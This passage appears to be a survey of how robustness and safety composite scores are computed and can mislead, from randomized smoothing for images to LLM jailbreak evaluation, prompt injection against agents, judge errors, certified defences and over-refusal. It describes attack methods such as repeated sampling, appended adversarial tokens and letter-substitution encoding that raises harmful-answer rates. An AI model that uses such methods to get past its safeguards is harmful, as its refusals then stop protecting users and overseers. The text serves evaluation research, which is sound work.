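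The experiments show that a method can reach the top of an ACR ranking even if it isn't designed to be robust on the whole dataset. They don't show that discarding hard pictures always does harm. Used alone at σ = 0.25, discarding raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.515 and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points, while the search for damaging noise on its own lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points. At σ = 1, discarding raised ACR from 0.534 to 0.665 but lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points.

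Earlier methods also seem to have implicitly shifted training toward easy pictures. Sun and colleagues compared how strongly easy and hard pictures affect the network's weights during training. With noise alone, an easy picture has 0.45 times the effect of a hard one, while with CAT-RS it has 4.28 times the effect. They also surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences. Seven claimed the best results based on ACR, although they did not improve certified accuracy at every radius. A face-recognition system trained with such a method could have an excellent ACR and still fail consistently on certain faces.

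Instead of a single number, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each, if the number of noisy copies and the confidence level are fixed. If those settings vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set, estimated from a large number of copies. One model is then better than another if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, it has a larger share of pictures with p above that threshold.

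This is a strict form of dominance, and it leaves many pairs unranked. In the table, noise-only training has higher clean accuracy than CAT-RS but lower certified accuracy at large radii, so neither dominates the other. Choosing σ separately for each radius also means the best figures can come from different networks, whereas a composite must use clean and certified accuracy from the same network.

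Nandi and colleagues suggest a less drastic remedy, comparing ACR only between models with the same clean accuracy. They show why the usual comparison at a fixed σ can mislead. Changing the test noise of one trained network from 0.25 to 0.30 raised its ACR from 0.545 to 0.584 and lowered its clean accuracy from 74.41% to 72.81%. Matching clean accuracy keeps such trade-offs from distorting the comparison, but ACR still favours large radii on easy pictures.

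### Between the average and the worst case

A picture does not count toward R if the model gets it wrong under even one of trillions of possible alterations. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey et al., 2022) proposes a more lenient standard, which counts a picture if the model is right under at least a share 1 − ρ of randomly drawn alterations, where ρ is a small chosen tolerance.

Suppose a model classifies four pictures correctly under 100%, 99.5%, 95% and 60% of the allowed alterations:

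| Measure | Pictures that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy under random alterations | each by its share | 88.6% |
| Probabilistic robustness, ρ = 10% | first three | 75% |
| Probabilistic robustness, ρ = 1% | first two | 50% |
| Worst-case accuracy R | first only | 25% |

Lowering ρ moves the measure from the average towards the worst case. The measure suits a camera that must cope with sensor noise, since nobody chooses the noise to cause an error. A developer may not want to give up clean accuracy to remove failures that would almost never happen by chance.

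Probabilistic robustness gives no guarantee against an adversary, who looks for the very alterations on which the tolerance allows the model to fail. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial alterations are easy to compute but rarely turn up by chance. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem, an extreme case, the adversary defeats the classifier that averages 10,000 weak features by shifting them all 0.06 in the same direction. Random shifts between −0.06 and 0.06 almost cancel out, typically moving the average by about 0.0003, while a typical input is 0.03 from the boundary. The classifier's probabilistic robustness is therefore about 99.9% for any practical ρ, although its worst-case accuracy is 0.1%.

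A composite that uses probabilistic robustness in place of R would give this classifier a nearly perfect score. Testing on more random alterations would not reveal the problem, because a tester would almost never draw the damaging ones.

Randomized smoothing also starts from the share of random alterations that a model classifies correctly, but it gives a worst-case guarantee because it replaces the base model with a smoothed one. If the base model is right on 99% of noisy copies of a picture, an adversary can still use one of the remaining 1%. The smoothed model takes a majority vote of the base model's predictions over fresh noise, so the adversary has to shift the picture far enough to change the majority.

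## What clean and worst-case performance mean for language models

An image classifier has one right label for each picture, and a budget such as 8/255 limits how much an adversary may change the picture. To calculate C or R for a language model, evaluators must first decide which requests count as ordinary, how an adversary may alter them and which replies count as failures. The earlier definitions still work when an adversary rewords a task that the model should do, but not in the usual safety test, because the attacked requests there are not altered versions of the ordinary ones.

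### The same task in different words

Suppose a language model classifies each of 100 film reviews as positive or negative, and an adversary may replace a few words in each review with synonyms. C and R mean the same as they did for pictures, and R still can't exceed C. *CluCERT* (2025) gives an example in which a small synonym substitution flips a model's answer, and adapts randomized smoothing to certify answers against such changes.

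Worst-case accuracy (R) can still appear to exceed clean accuracy (C) if only one rewording is tested and accuracy on it is taken as R. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly in the original wording and 82 in a second wording. R counts only the questions it answers correctly in both wordings. If there are 74 of those, R is 74%, not 82%, and the gap between C and R is six points.

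Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A tester needs a rule for scoring each wording, such as counting the model as correct if at least nine of ten answers are right, and has to use the same rule for both C and R.

### Harmful and harmless requests

A safety test starts from requests that the model should refuse. AdvBench, a widely used collection, has 520 of them. The tester runs an attack on each request and reports the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests that get a harmful answer. One minus the ASR stands in for R. For C, testers usually take a separate set of harmless requests and measure how many the model answers properly.

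The table shows how this works for a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) trains the filter and introduces erase-and-check, a method for defending it against added text.

| | Filter alone | With erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts passed | 100% | 98% |
| Harmful prompts flagged, no attack | 100% | 100% |
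| Harmful prompts flagged, under attack | 0% | 100% (certified) |

If the first row is C and the third is R, the defended filter has a robustness gap of −2 points. The measurements are fine, but their difference isn't meaningful, because the gap should count inputs that a model gets right until an adversary alters them, and nobody attacked the harmless prompts. The second and third rows use the same kind of prompt, so the difference between them is a real robustness gap, which is 100 points for the filter alone and zero with erase-and-check.

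Several properties of composites depend on R being no greater than C, which need not hold when the two rates come from different requests. With equal weights, a score of 65 then allows R to be anywhere from 30% to 100%, rather than from 30% to 65%. The harmonic mean can also give robustness less weight than clean performance. For a model that answers 50% of harmless requests and refuses 90% of attacked ones, the harmonic mean implies a robustness weight of 0.24, whereas for image classifiers that weight is never below one half.

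If w is the share of requests that are attacks, a linear composite still forecasts the share of all requests that the model handles properly. But the success rates on ordinary requests and on attacks need not be related, and a developer can improve either one by changing how readily the model refuses.

### Why "clean" needs two numbers

A language model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score, because refusing is the correct response to every harmful request in the test. Evaluations therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests.

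An ordinary test of ability may miss over-refusal. A set of maths problems contains nothing that sounds dangerous, so a model could do well on it and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The invented figures below show what happens when a composite uses only one kind of clean performance.

| Model | Maths problems solved | Harmless requests answered | Attacks refused | Average of maths and attacks | Average of harmless requests and attacks |
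|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| Cautious | 80% | 60% | 95% | 87.5 | 77.5 |
| Permissive | 80% | 98% | 70% | 75 | 84 |

Which model scores higher depends on what "clean" means: the cautious one does if it means maths, and the permissive one does if it means harmless requests. Neither average is wrong, but the label "clean performance" doesn't show which one was used. Both averages also give 50 points to a useless model, which would get zero under a harmonic mean. Dynaboard's robustness measure similarly rewarded a classifier that ignored its input.

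Harmful requests raise a similar problem, because developers disagree about what a model should refuse. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety tests mix up alignment (what the model is supposed to do) with robustness (whether it keeps doing it under attack). In the paper's example, some benchmarks count reproducing a copyrighted text as a security failure, but some models will reproduce such texts for anyone who asks, because their developers never trained them to refuse.

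Suppose a test has 75 requests for dangerous information and 25 for copyrighted text. Two models each refuse 90% of the dangerous requests under attack. The first also refuses 90% of the copyright requests, while the second has no rule against them and refuses none. Their overall scores are 90% and 67.5%. The 22.5-point difference comes entirely from a design choice, not from a difference in stability under attack.

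Schwinn and colleagues propose testing each type of harm separately and working on smaller problems where success is easy to measure. They also want more research on open models, which other groups can retest, and shared leaderboards with standard settings. They accept that someone still has to assess the harms together. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider more than one well-measured harm, but separate results at least let the developer leave out categories that don't match the model's rules.

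### Agents that read untrusted text

An agent is a language model that acts for a user, for example by reading email, browsing the web or running programs. An adversary with no direct access to the agent can still plant instructions in a page or message that it will read. This is called prompt injection, and it calls for three rates:

- task success without attack, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted anything;
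- task success under attack, the share it completes when the text it reads contains planted instructions;
- attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which it carries out the adversary's instructions.

The last two don't add up to 100%, because an agent can do both jobs or neither. Take an agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks without an attack, with these invented results when an adversary plants an instruction:

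| | Ignores the planted instruction | Follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the user's task | 50 | 15 |
| Doesn't complete it | 25 | 10 |

Task success under attack is 65% and the attack success rate is 25%. Only 50 of the 100 runs ended as the user would want, with the task done and the adversary ignored. Readers couldn't work out this number from the two published rates, which are consistent with any number from 40 to 65.

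Counting those runs gives a proper R for agents, which is the share of tasks that the agent completes, without obeying the adversary, under every text the threat model allows. The adversary may choose to plant nothing, so R can't exceed the task success rate without an attack. In the example, R is at most 50% and the gap is at least 30 points. An agent that gives up whenever it sees a suspicious instruction has an attack success rate of zero, but the tasks it abandons don't count toward R.

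### How many attempts the adversary gets

Because replies are partly random, an adversary can send the same request again and hope for a different answer. If a request gets a harmful answer with probability p on each independent attempt, it gets at least one in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging this probability over the requests gives the share of requests broken after k attempts. The table compares three models with an ASR of 1% on a single attempt.

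| Attempts per request | Every request fails 1% of the time | One in ten fails 10% of the time, the rest never | One in 100 always fails, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% | 1% |

Neither single-attempt ASR nor a composite built on it can distinguish these models. The first column is the worst possible case for a given average, because when requests vary in difficulty, some are harder to break than average.

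The third model isn't safer in every respect, though. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define aggregate risk as the probability that at least one of n queries gets a harmful answer when users send each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For 100 different requests, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% for the first model and 100% for the third, which always fails on one of the requests. Someone who wants to prevent any harmful answer would prefer the first model if users make each request only once. The third is far better against a determined attacker with a particular request in mind.

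If a request has any chance of getting a harmful answer, it will eventually get one when attempts are unlimited. A strict worst-case R would then count only the requests that can never get a harmful answer, and there may be none. The threat model therefore has to specify the number of attempts, just as it specified the 8/255 limit for pictures.

### Counting computation instead of attempts

Ten attempts with one attack method can require much more computation than ten with another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots a risk-compute curve, which shows the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computation spent per request. Each point on the curve corresponds to a number of attempts, up to ten, and an attack stops as soon as it succeeds. The computation includes running the target model, any model that assists the attack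 and the judge that checks the answers.

They summarise each curve by the computation needed to break half the requests, which they record as infinite if the attack doesn't break half within ten attempts. They tested small open models with template-based, iterative and gradient-based attacks. The next table shows results for Tulu3, an eight-billion-parameter model, over the course of its training, using 200 harmful requests and the template-based attack. A TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations.

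| Tulu3 after | TFLOPs to break half | ASR after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training on text | 9.2 | 100% |
| Training on example answers | 52.4 | 50% |
| Training on preferred answers | 40.9 | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 25.7 | 90% |

The model was hardest to break after the second stage, and the two later stages undid much of that progress. A developer who tests only the final version would not notice the decline. In this case, the ordinary attack success rate (ASR) follows the same pattern as the cost.

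A comparison of Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training, SafeRL, is less straightforward. These are the attack success rates after ten attempts:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 36% | 67% |
| Iterative | 98% | 75% |
| Template-based | 86% | 83% |
| Average of the three | 73% | 75% |
| Highest of the three | 98% | 83% |

Safety training made the model much more vulnerable to the gradient-based attack. The original is slightly safer on average, but R depends on the most effective attack, and SafeRL does better on that measure, with an R of at most 17% compared with at most 2% for the original. The curves for the iterative attack also cross, with the original more robust at small budgets and SafeRL more robust at large ones. Even a full curve averages over large differences between categories of harm. Under the template-based attack, breaking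 half the requests in SafeRL's most vulnerable category takes about a fifth of the budget needed in its least vulnerable one.

The compute an attack needs depends on the model's size as well as its resistance, because larger models take more compute to run. For the gradient-based attack, the compute needed to succeed on half the requests rises twentyfold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one with about 14 times as many parameters. Much of this increase comes from the extra compute each attempt takes. The drop in attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is more resistant. With templates, the ASR drops only from 99% to 94%.

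The absolute compute figures also need checking. Ehghaghi and colleagues say the judge reads about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. By their formula, their eight-billion-parameter judge would need at least 29 TFLOPs to read one answer, yet they report only 8.2 TFLOPs for the whole template-based attack on the smallest model. Attackers who read the answers themselves wouldn't need that judge. The method seems useful, but these figures don't show how much compute an attack on a commercial system would take. The tests cover only small open models and no attacks designed around a particular defence.

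### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer may test a thousand requests before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones and colleagues try to account for this difference by estimating the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, even if every answer they see is harmless. They then examine how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

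Their forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
3. Extend the line to rarer queries.

For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 typically has p = 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If these scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries divides it by 1.5 again. The forecast p for the most dangerous query is then about 0.2% in 10,000 queries and 1.7% in 100,000. A behaviour that looked negligible in testing would therefore be a practical concern after release.

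Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, mostly by calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts that were too low, which give false reassurance, occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

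In a smaller test, researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts all assume that later queries resemble the test queries, which is false when an attacker studies the model and changes approach. They are therefore more useful for estimating failures in ordinary use, or when many people try a known method, than for estimating R. They could still improve a composite by replacing "no failures in 1,000 tests" with an estimated failure rate at the scale of actual use.

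### Errors made by the judge

An image classifier's label either matches the correct one or doesn't, but a person or program has to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful. Large tests usually use a program.

IBM's *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric* (2025), documentation for software that monitors AI systems, describes one of the simplest judges. The program compares each answer with a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. A model that asks what the user means or changes the subject therefore fails, so IBM describes the score as a lower bound on the model's actual robustness.

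That can hold only for the prompts in the test. Suppose that of 100 attack prompts, a model refuses 80 using phrases on the list, deflects ten harmlessly and obeys ten. Its score is 0.80, although it resisted 90. But if an adversary who can adapt his prompts would succeed on half the requests, R is 0.50. The score then understates the model's resistance to these prompts and overstates its worst-case performance. A better judge would remove only the first error, which comes from the phrase list, because the second comes from the fixed set of prompts. The phrase list could also overstate resistance, because an answer can begin with an apology and still provide what the user asked for.

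In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to prompts caused statistically significant changes in attack success rate in seven open models. They conclude that existing benchmarks alone may miss vulnerabilities.

Many researchers now use another language model as the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four such judges against 6,642 human labels of answers from four open models under several attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, guessing would be right half the time. One widely used judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified harmful requests and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Agreement between judges didn't help much, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

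Judges are probably more accurate in ordinary use than these results suggest. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. For the same reason, the study can't measure how many harmful answers judges miss. Many of the flagged answers were harmless, so an attack success rate (ASR) based on a judge's flags can be too high.

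A judge's false alarms distort the results much more when an attack makes repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. After 1,000 attempts per request, the test would count 63% of the requests as broken. This may be why, in one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relies on very many attempts had the highest attack success rate (ASR) before correction and the lowest after it.

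The correction multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. If the reported ASR is 90% and the judge's precision is 30%, the corrected ASR is 27%, and a composite with equal weights would rise by 31.5 points. The study also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, which gives more chances to find a real failure.

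### What researchers can certify

Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check gives a guarantee against text that an adversary adds to a harmful prompt. In its simplest form it protects against additions at the end:

1. Run the safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again, then remove another, up to a limit of d tokens.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

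If the adversary added no more than d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful prompt, so the procedure must catch the altered prompt if the filter recognises the original. The certified accuracy is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, which Kumar and colleagues measured without running any attack. That accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with the smaller DistilBERT model they trained for the purpose, though they tested DistilBERT on only 120 harmful prompts.

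The certificate alone is weak evidence that the system is useful, because a filter that flags everything also has a certified accuracy of 100%. Each extra version of a harmless prompt that the system checks is another chance for a false alarm. With d = 20, erase-and-check passed 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and the rates might be lower for real questions that touch on dangerous subjects.

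Stronger adversaries also make the procedure slower. If the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt, it has to try removing every possible combination of tokens. For a 20-token prompt with up to six added tokens, it has to check 60,460 versions, compared with seven if tokens can only be added at the end. With DistilBERT, the average time per harmless prompt was 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. The procedure still passed more than 99% of harmless prompts, probably because the training data included shortened harmless prompts.

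The guarantee covers added tokens only. A user who expresses the same harmful request in entirely different words is outside the threat model.

SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the adversarial text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models and found that attack success rates fell gradually and did not reach zero. In one of their fitted curves, about 10% of attacks still worked after ten characters had changed.

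They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack survives such changes with probability at most ε. In their example, ε is 5%, k is six and the defence uses ten copies. Their formula then gives each copy at least a 92% chance of stopping the attack, and the vote a more than 99.9% chance.

This assumes that every attack has the same small chance of surviving, but the 5% is an average over many attacks. If one attack in 20 survives almost any change and the others never do, voting doesn't stop that one, so the defence stops only about 95% of attacks. The same problem arises with repeated attempts, where one average rate can describe very different models. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

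Some newer defences may lose less performance on harmless requests. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report 94.1% "benign utility" on Llama 3, compared with 74.3% for defences that alter characters. Their method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The 1.2% figure comes from running attacks, so it isn't a certified rate, although the method also provides certificates. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) claims a guarantee for any language model, including closed ones.

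*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many tokens an adversary could replace before a safety detector's robustness certificate fails. The average over AdvBench prompts was 2.02 tokens for a randomized detector based on GPT-4o and 6.41 for one based on Llama 3, but the Llama 3 figure covers only replacements within a region at the end of the prompt.

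The attack-based upper bounds are much less strict. Under a strong attack that added 20 tokens to each of 50 AdvBench prompts, refusal rates were 62% to 88% with three randomized defences, but at most 2% with the fixed defences. Chen and colleagues don't believe the high figures, because randomness can prevent an attack from finding failures that exist.

They also point out that 20 tokens are enough to change what a prompt means. A user could add a sentence asking the model to refuse and explain the danger, which arguably makes the request harmless, so a detector that passes it hasn't made a mistake. With images, researchers could avoid this problem by limiting changes to ones too small to turn a cat into a truck. No token limit can do the same for language, because a single "not" can reverse a request.

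## Tracking alignment stability with composite scores

A language model that behaves as its developer intends in one test may fail when a user rewords the request, prolongs the conversation or searches harder for a weakness, and the next version of the model may behave differently again. Alignment stability is the extent to which the intended behaviour persists through these changes. Rewordings, longer conversations and harder searches vary the test for a single model, whereas comparing scores across versions requires keeping the test the same.

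### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, tested whether models keep both their abilities and their refusals when text is rewritten in a different form. They rewrote text with a simple reversible rule, in most experiments a fixed letter substitution, and converted the answers back before scoring them. Models usually can't work with such text unaided, so the researchers first trained them on it or put examples in the prompt. They then gave each model three ability tests and a set of harmful requests in both original and rewritten form, with 100 items per test.

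The table shows models that they trained, with accuracy averaged over the three ability tests. The first row is GPT-4.1 mini before that training.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary text | Accuracy, altered text | Harmful answers, ordinary text | Harmful answers, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, untrained | 85.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.2% | 77.0% | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 51.9% | 57.9% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
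| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 37.7% | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.3% | 50.6% | 80.3% | 78.0% |

After training, GPT-4.1 mini was almost as accurate on altered text as on ordinary text, but its rate of harmful answers was 61 percentage points higher on altered text. The harmonic mean of its accuracy and the share of harmful requests it resisted was 82.2 on ordinary text and 38.5 on altered text. A developer who tracked only the score on ordinary text would have had no warning of the harmful answers on altered text. In a training run of Llama3-8B, the rate of harmful answers stayed low on ordinary text but climbed on altered text.

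The untrained GPT-4.1 mini gave no harmful answers to altered requests because it failed to understand them. It also got none of the altered ability questions right. It would score 50 on a plain average of accuracy and resistance and zero on a harmonic mean, as would a model that refuses everything.

The pattern has exceptions. Mistral-7B already answered most harmful requests in ordinary text, so its safety could not fall much further. Qwen2.5-7B lost both its safety and much of its ability. Most of the loss in ability came from school mathematics problems, where its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 4.7%.

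The results in the table are also harder to interpret because the researchers included harmful examples in the altered form during training, though they report that the effect can appear with harmless training examples alone. The tests on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet are easier to interpret because those models received examples only in the prompt. Gemini's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while its accuracy on the three ability tests fell by 7.3, 0 and 2.0 points. Claude's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 12.0%.

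Few users write in substituted letters, and Li and colleagues limit their conclusions mostly to this controlled setting. The design still suits tracking because, unlike most safety tests, it alters harmless tasks and harmful requests in the same way, so it can show whether the alteration affects refusals more than ability.

### Drift over a conversation

In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 in conversations with increasing pressure. Each conversation starts from a harmless question, such as how to resolve a workplace dispute fairly. Another language model rewrites the question to add two of five kinds of pressure: time pressure, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception and conflict of interest. Each later round adds another pressure and builds on the tested model's previous reply.

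The researchers score every reply for toxic wording, unsafe advice, refusal and signs of explanation (words such as "because"). Drift is the distance between the scores in successive rounds:

drift = √(sum of the squared changes in the scores)

If only the score for unsafe advice changes, drift is 0.2 whether the score rises from 0.1 to 0.3 or falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Drift shows how much behaviour changed but not whether it got worse, so a developer also needs the scores.

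Jamshidi and colleagues report that the models differed substantially and that some deterioration would not show up in single-round tests. Averaging over rounds can also hide deterioration. Suppose one version gives acceptable replies in 94% of conversations in each of five rounds, while another's rate falls from 98% to 97%, 95%, 92% and 88%. Both average 94%, but only the second gets worse as the conversation continues.

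Their own composite, the Robustness Index, has a different problem:

deviation = 0.7 × unsafe advice + 0.3 × toxic wording

index = max(0, 1 − deviation + refusal)

The refusal score is the share of a fixed list of refusal phrases that appears in the reply. A helpful and harmless answer to the workplace question gets an index of 1. If the list has 20 phrases, a refusal that uses two of them gets 1.1, and one that uses four gets 1.2. A model therefore scores higher for refusing a question it ought to answer than for answering it well, and higher for a wordy refusal than for a short one.

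The researchers acknowledge that a model could get high refusal scores by refusing everything. They argue that the distribution of scores and the drift would reveal this. But a model that always refused in the same words would have zero drift and a uniformly high index, so it would look stable on both measures. Since the conversations start from harmless questions, a better measure would be the share of replies that are both safe and useful.

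Building each round on the model's previous reply makes the test more like a real conversation. It also means that two versions face different conversations from the second round onwards, even if they start with the same question, so a difference in round five may come from a reply in round one. To rule out that effect, a developer could also give every version the same fixed transcript and compare only the next reply.

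### Rising search effort

An older experiment tracked how well models hold up as an attacker keeps improving his prompts. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models (124 million parameters) to avoid producing offensive text, personal information or badly formatted code. They compared ordinary training with several methods that use feedback from the start. In conditional training, for example, the model learns from text labeled "good" or "bad", and users then ask it for the good kind.

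For each model and task, an attacking language model tried to provoke the unwanted behaviour over ten rounds:

1. Score every prompt in a pool by how bad the target model's replies to it are.
2. Pick four prompts at random, favouring those that worked best.
3. Show these to the attacking model, ask it for 20 new prompts and add them to the pool.

The researchers repeated the procedure ten times and plotted the average badness of replies to all prompts in the pool. Conditional training and filtering out bad text gave the best final scores overall. On offensive text and personal information, the conditionally trained models still scored up to ten times better than ordinary ones after ten rounds. But scores for every feedback method were still getting worse in the tenth round, with no clear levelling off.

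A composite that used the tenth-round result would therefore depend on where the researchers stopped. The full curve also shows how much more effort an attack takes, as does the computation needed to break half the requests. On personal information, models trained with feedback from the start took ten rounds to reach the level of failure that models with feedback only at the end reached after one.

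The pool average still understates the worst case, because it includes old prompts that work badly. If ten equal batches of prompts, from oldest to newest, scored 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10, the pool would average 0.055, although the newest batch was nearly twice as damaging. Scores from different years are also hard to compare if the attacking model has changed, because a rise in failures could mean that the tested model is weaker or that the attacker is stronger.

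Averaging over types of harm would also hide how much a method's robustness varies between them. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of bad text, was by far the most robust method on offensive text and the least robust on personal information.

### A harmonic mean of three rates

Some researchers merge safety, helpfulness and ability into one score. In *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*, Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026) test reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They compute three averages:

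- jailbreak resistance, over five tests, each scored once for the model's working and once for its final answer;
- harmless requests answered, over three tests;
- task utility, over two mathematics tests and one of general knowledge.

They chose the harmonic mean of the three as their overall score so that safety gains could not come at the expense of helpfulness or utility.

The table gives results for one model, DSLLaMA3-8B. STAR trains it on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. ARCF adds misleading earlier conversations to half of the training examples and keeps the correct answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, here uses both harmful and harmless requests. The component averages and the plain average come from recalculating the published results.

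| | Original | STAR | STAR with ARCF | GRPO with ARCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | 39.3 | 43.8 | 62.9 | 68.8 |
| Harmless requests answered | 95.7 | 49.2 | 51.8 | 93.3 |
| Task utility | 54.4 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| Harmonic mean | 55.24 | 49.43 | 56.55 | 68.58 |
| Plain average | 63.1 | 50.0 | 56.9 | 72.1 |

The harmonic mean rightly penalises STAR, which gained little resistance and refused half of the harmless requests, and puts GRPO with ARCF well ahead. But it scores STAR with ARCF slightly higher than the original model, even though refusals of harmless requests rose from about 4% to 48%, a change most users would notice long before the gain in resistance.

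The score rises because jailbreak resistance is the original model's weakest component. At that model's values, one more point of resistance raises the score as much as about six more points of harmless requests answered (95.7/39.3, squared). The harmonic mean prevents a high score only when a component is very low, and 51.8 is close to the other two components. The plain average falls by six points, so the apparent improvement depends on the choice of mean.

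The composite score also depends on the choice of attacks. About two-thirds of the gain in resistance comes from a single test, which uses the same type of attack that ARCF trains the model to withstand. Without the two tests that use this attack, one for resistance and one for over-refusal, the original model would score 58.6 and STAR with ARCF would score 58.3. A developer who keeps training against an attack used in the tracking tests can therefore raise the score faster than general resistance improves.

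Averaging over attacks also hides the worst case. Another model, DSQwen3-8B, has the best score in the comparison, 82.34, after GRPO with ARCF. But an attacker who can choose a method would choose H-CoT, which succeeds most often against this model and leaves only 40% of its final answers safe. Using that 40% instead of the average resistance of 79.3 would lower the harmonic mean to 61.4. The H-CoT results all come in steps of two points, which suggests a test of about 50 requests, so the exact figure is uncertain.

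### Scores that depend on which models are in the table

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, takes a different approach. This one-person hackathon project tested twelve models with 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts. Pal's composite is the geometric mean of four sub-scores:

- the attack success rate with jailbreak prompts;
- the share of confused replies, which neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply;
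- the uplift, or how many points the jailbreak prompts add to the attack success rate;
- the difference in attack success between requests about cybercrime and requests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons.

Low values are better on all four. To put them on one scale, Pal gives the best of the twelve models 100 and the worst 0:

sub-score = 100 × (worst value − model's value) / (worst value − best value)

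Phi-3.5-mini, for example, has an attack success rate of 25.4%. The worst rate is 70.8% and the best is 9.4%, so its first sub-score is 100 × (70.8 − 25.4)/(70.8 − 9.4) = 73.9.

The formula makes each model's score depend on the other models. The table shows the composite recalculated from Pal's published figures after adding a hypothetical thirteenth model with an attack success rate of 95%, a confused-reply rate of 40%, an uplift of 75 points and a difference between harm categories of 40 points. The calculation assumes that the largest difference between categories among the original twelve is Qwen2.5-0.5B's 33.9 points.

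| Model | Score among the twelve | Score after adding the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84 | 87 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 78 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0 | 22 |

Qwen2.5-7B gains 15 points without any change in its behaviour. Gemini-2.5-Pro keeps its 100 only because the added model is worse on every sub-score. A new model that beat Gemini-2.5-Pro on any sub-score would lower Gemini-2.5-Pro's composite.

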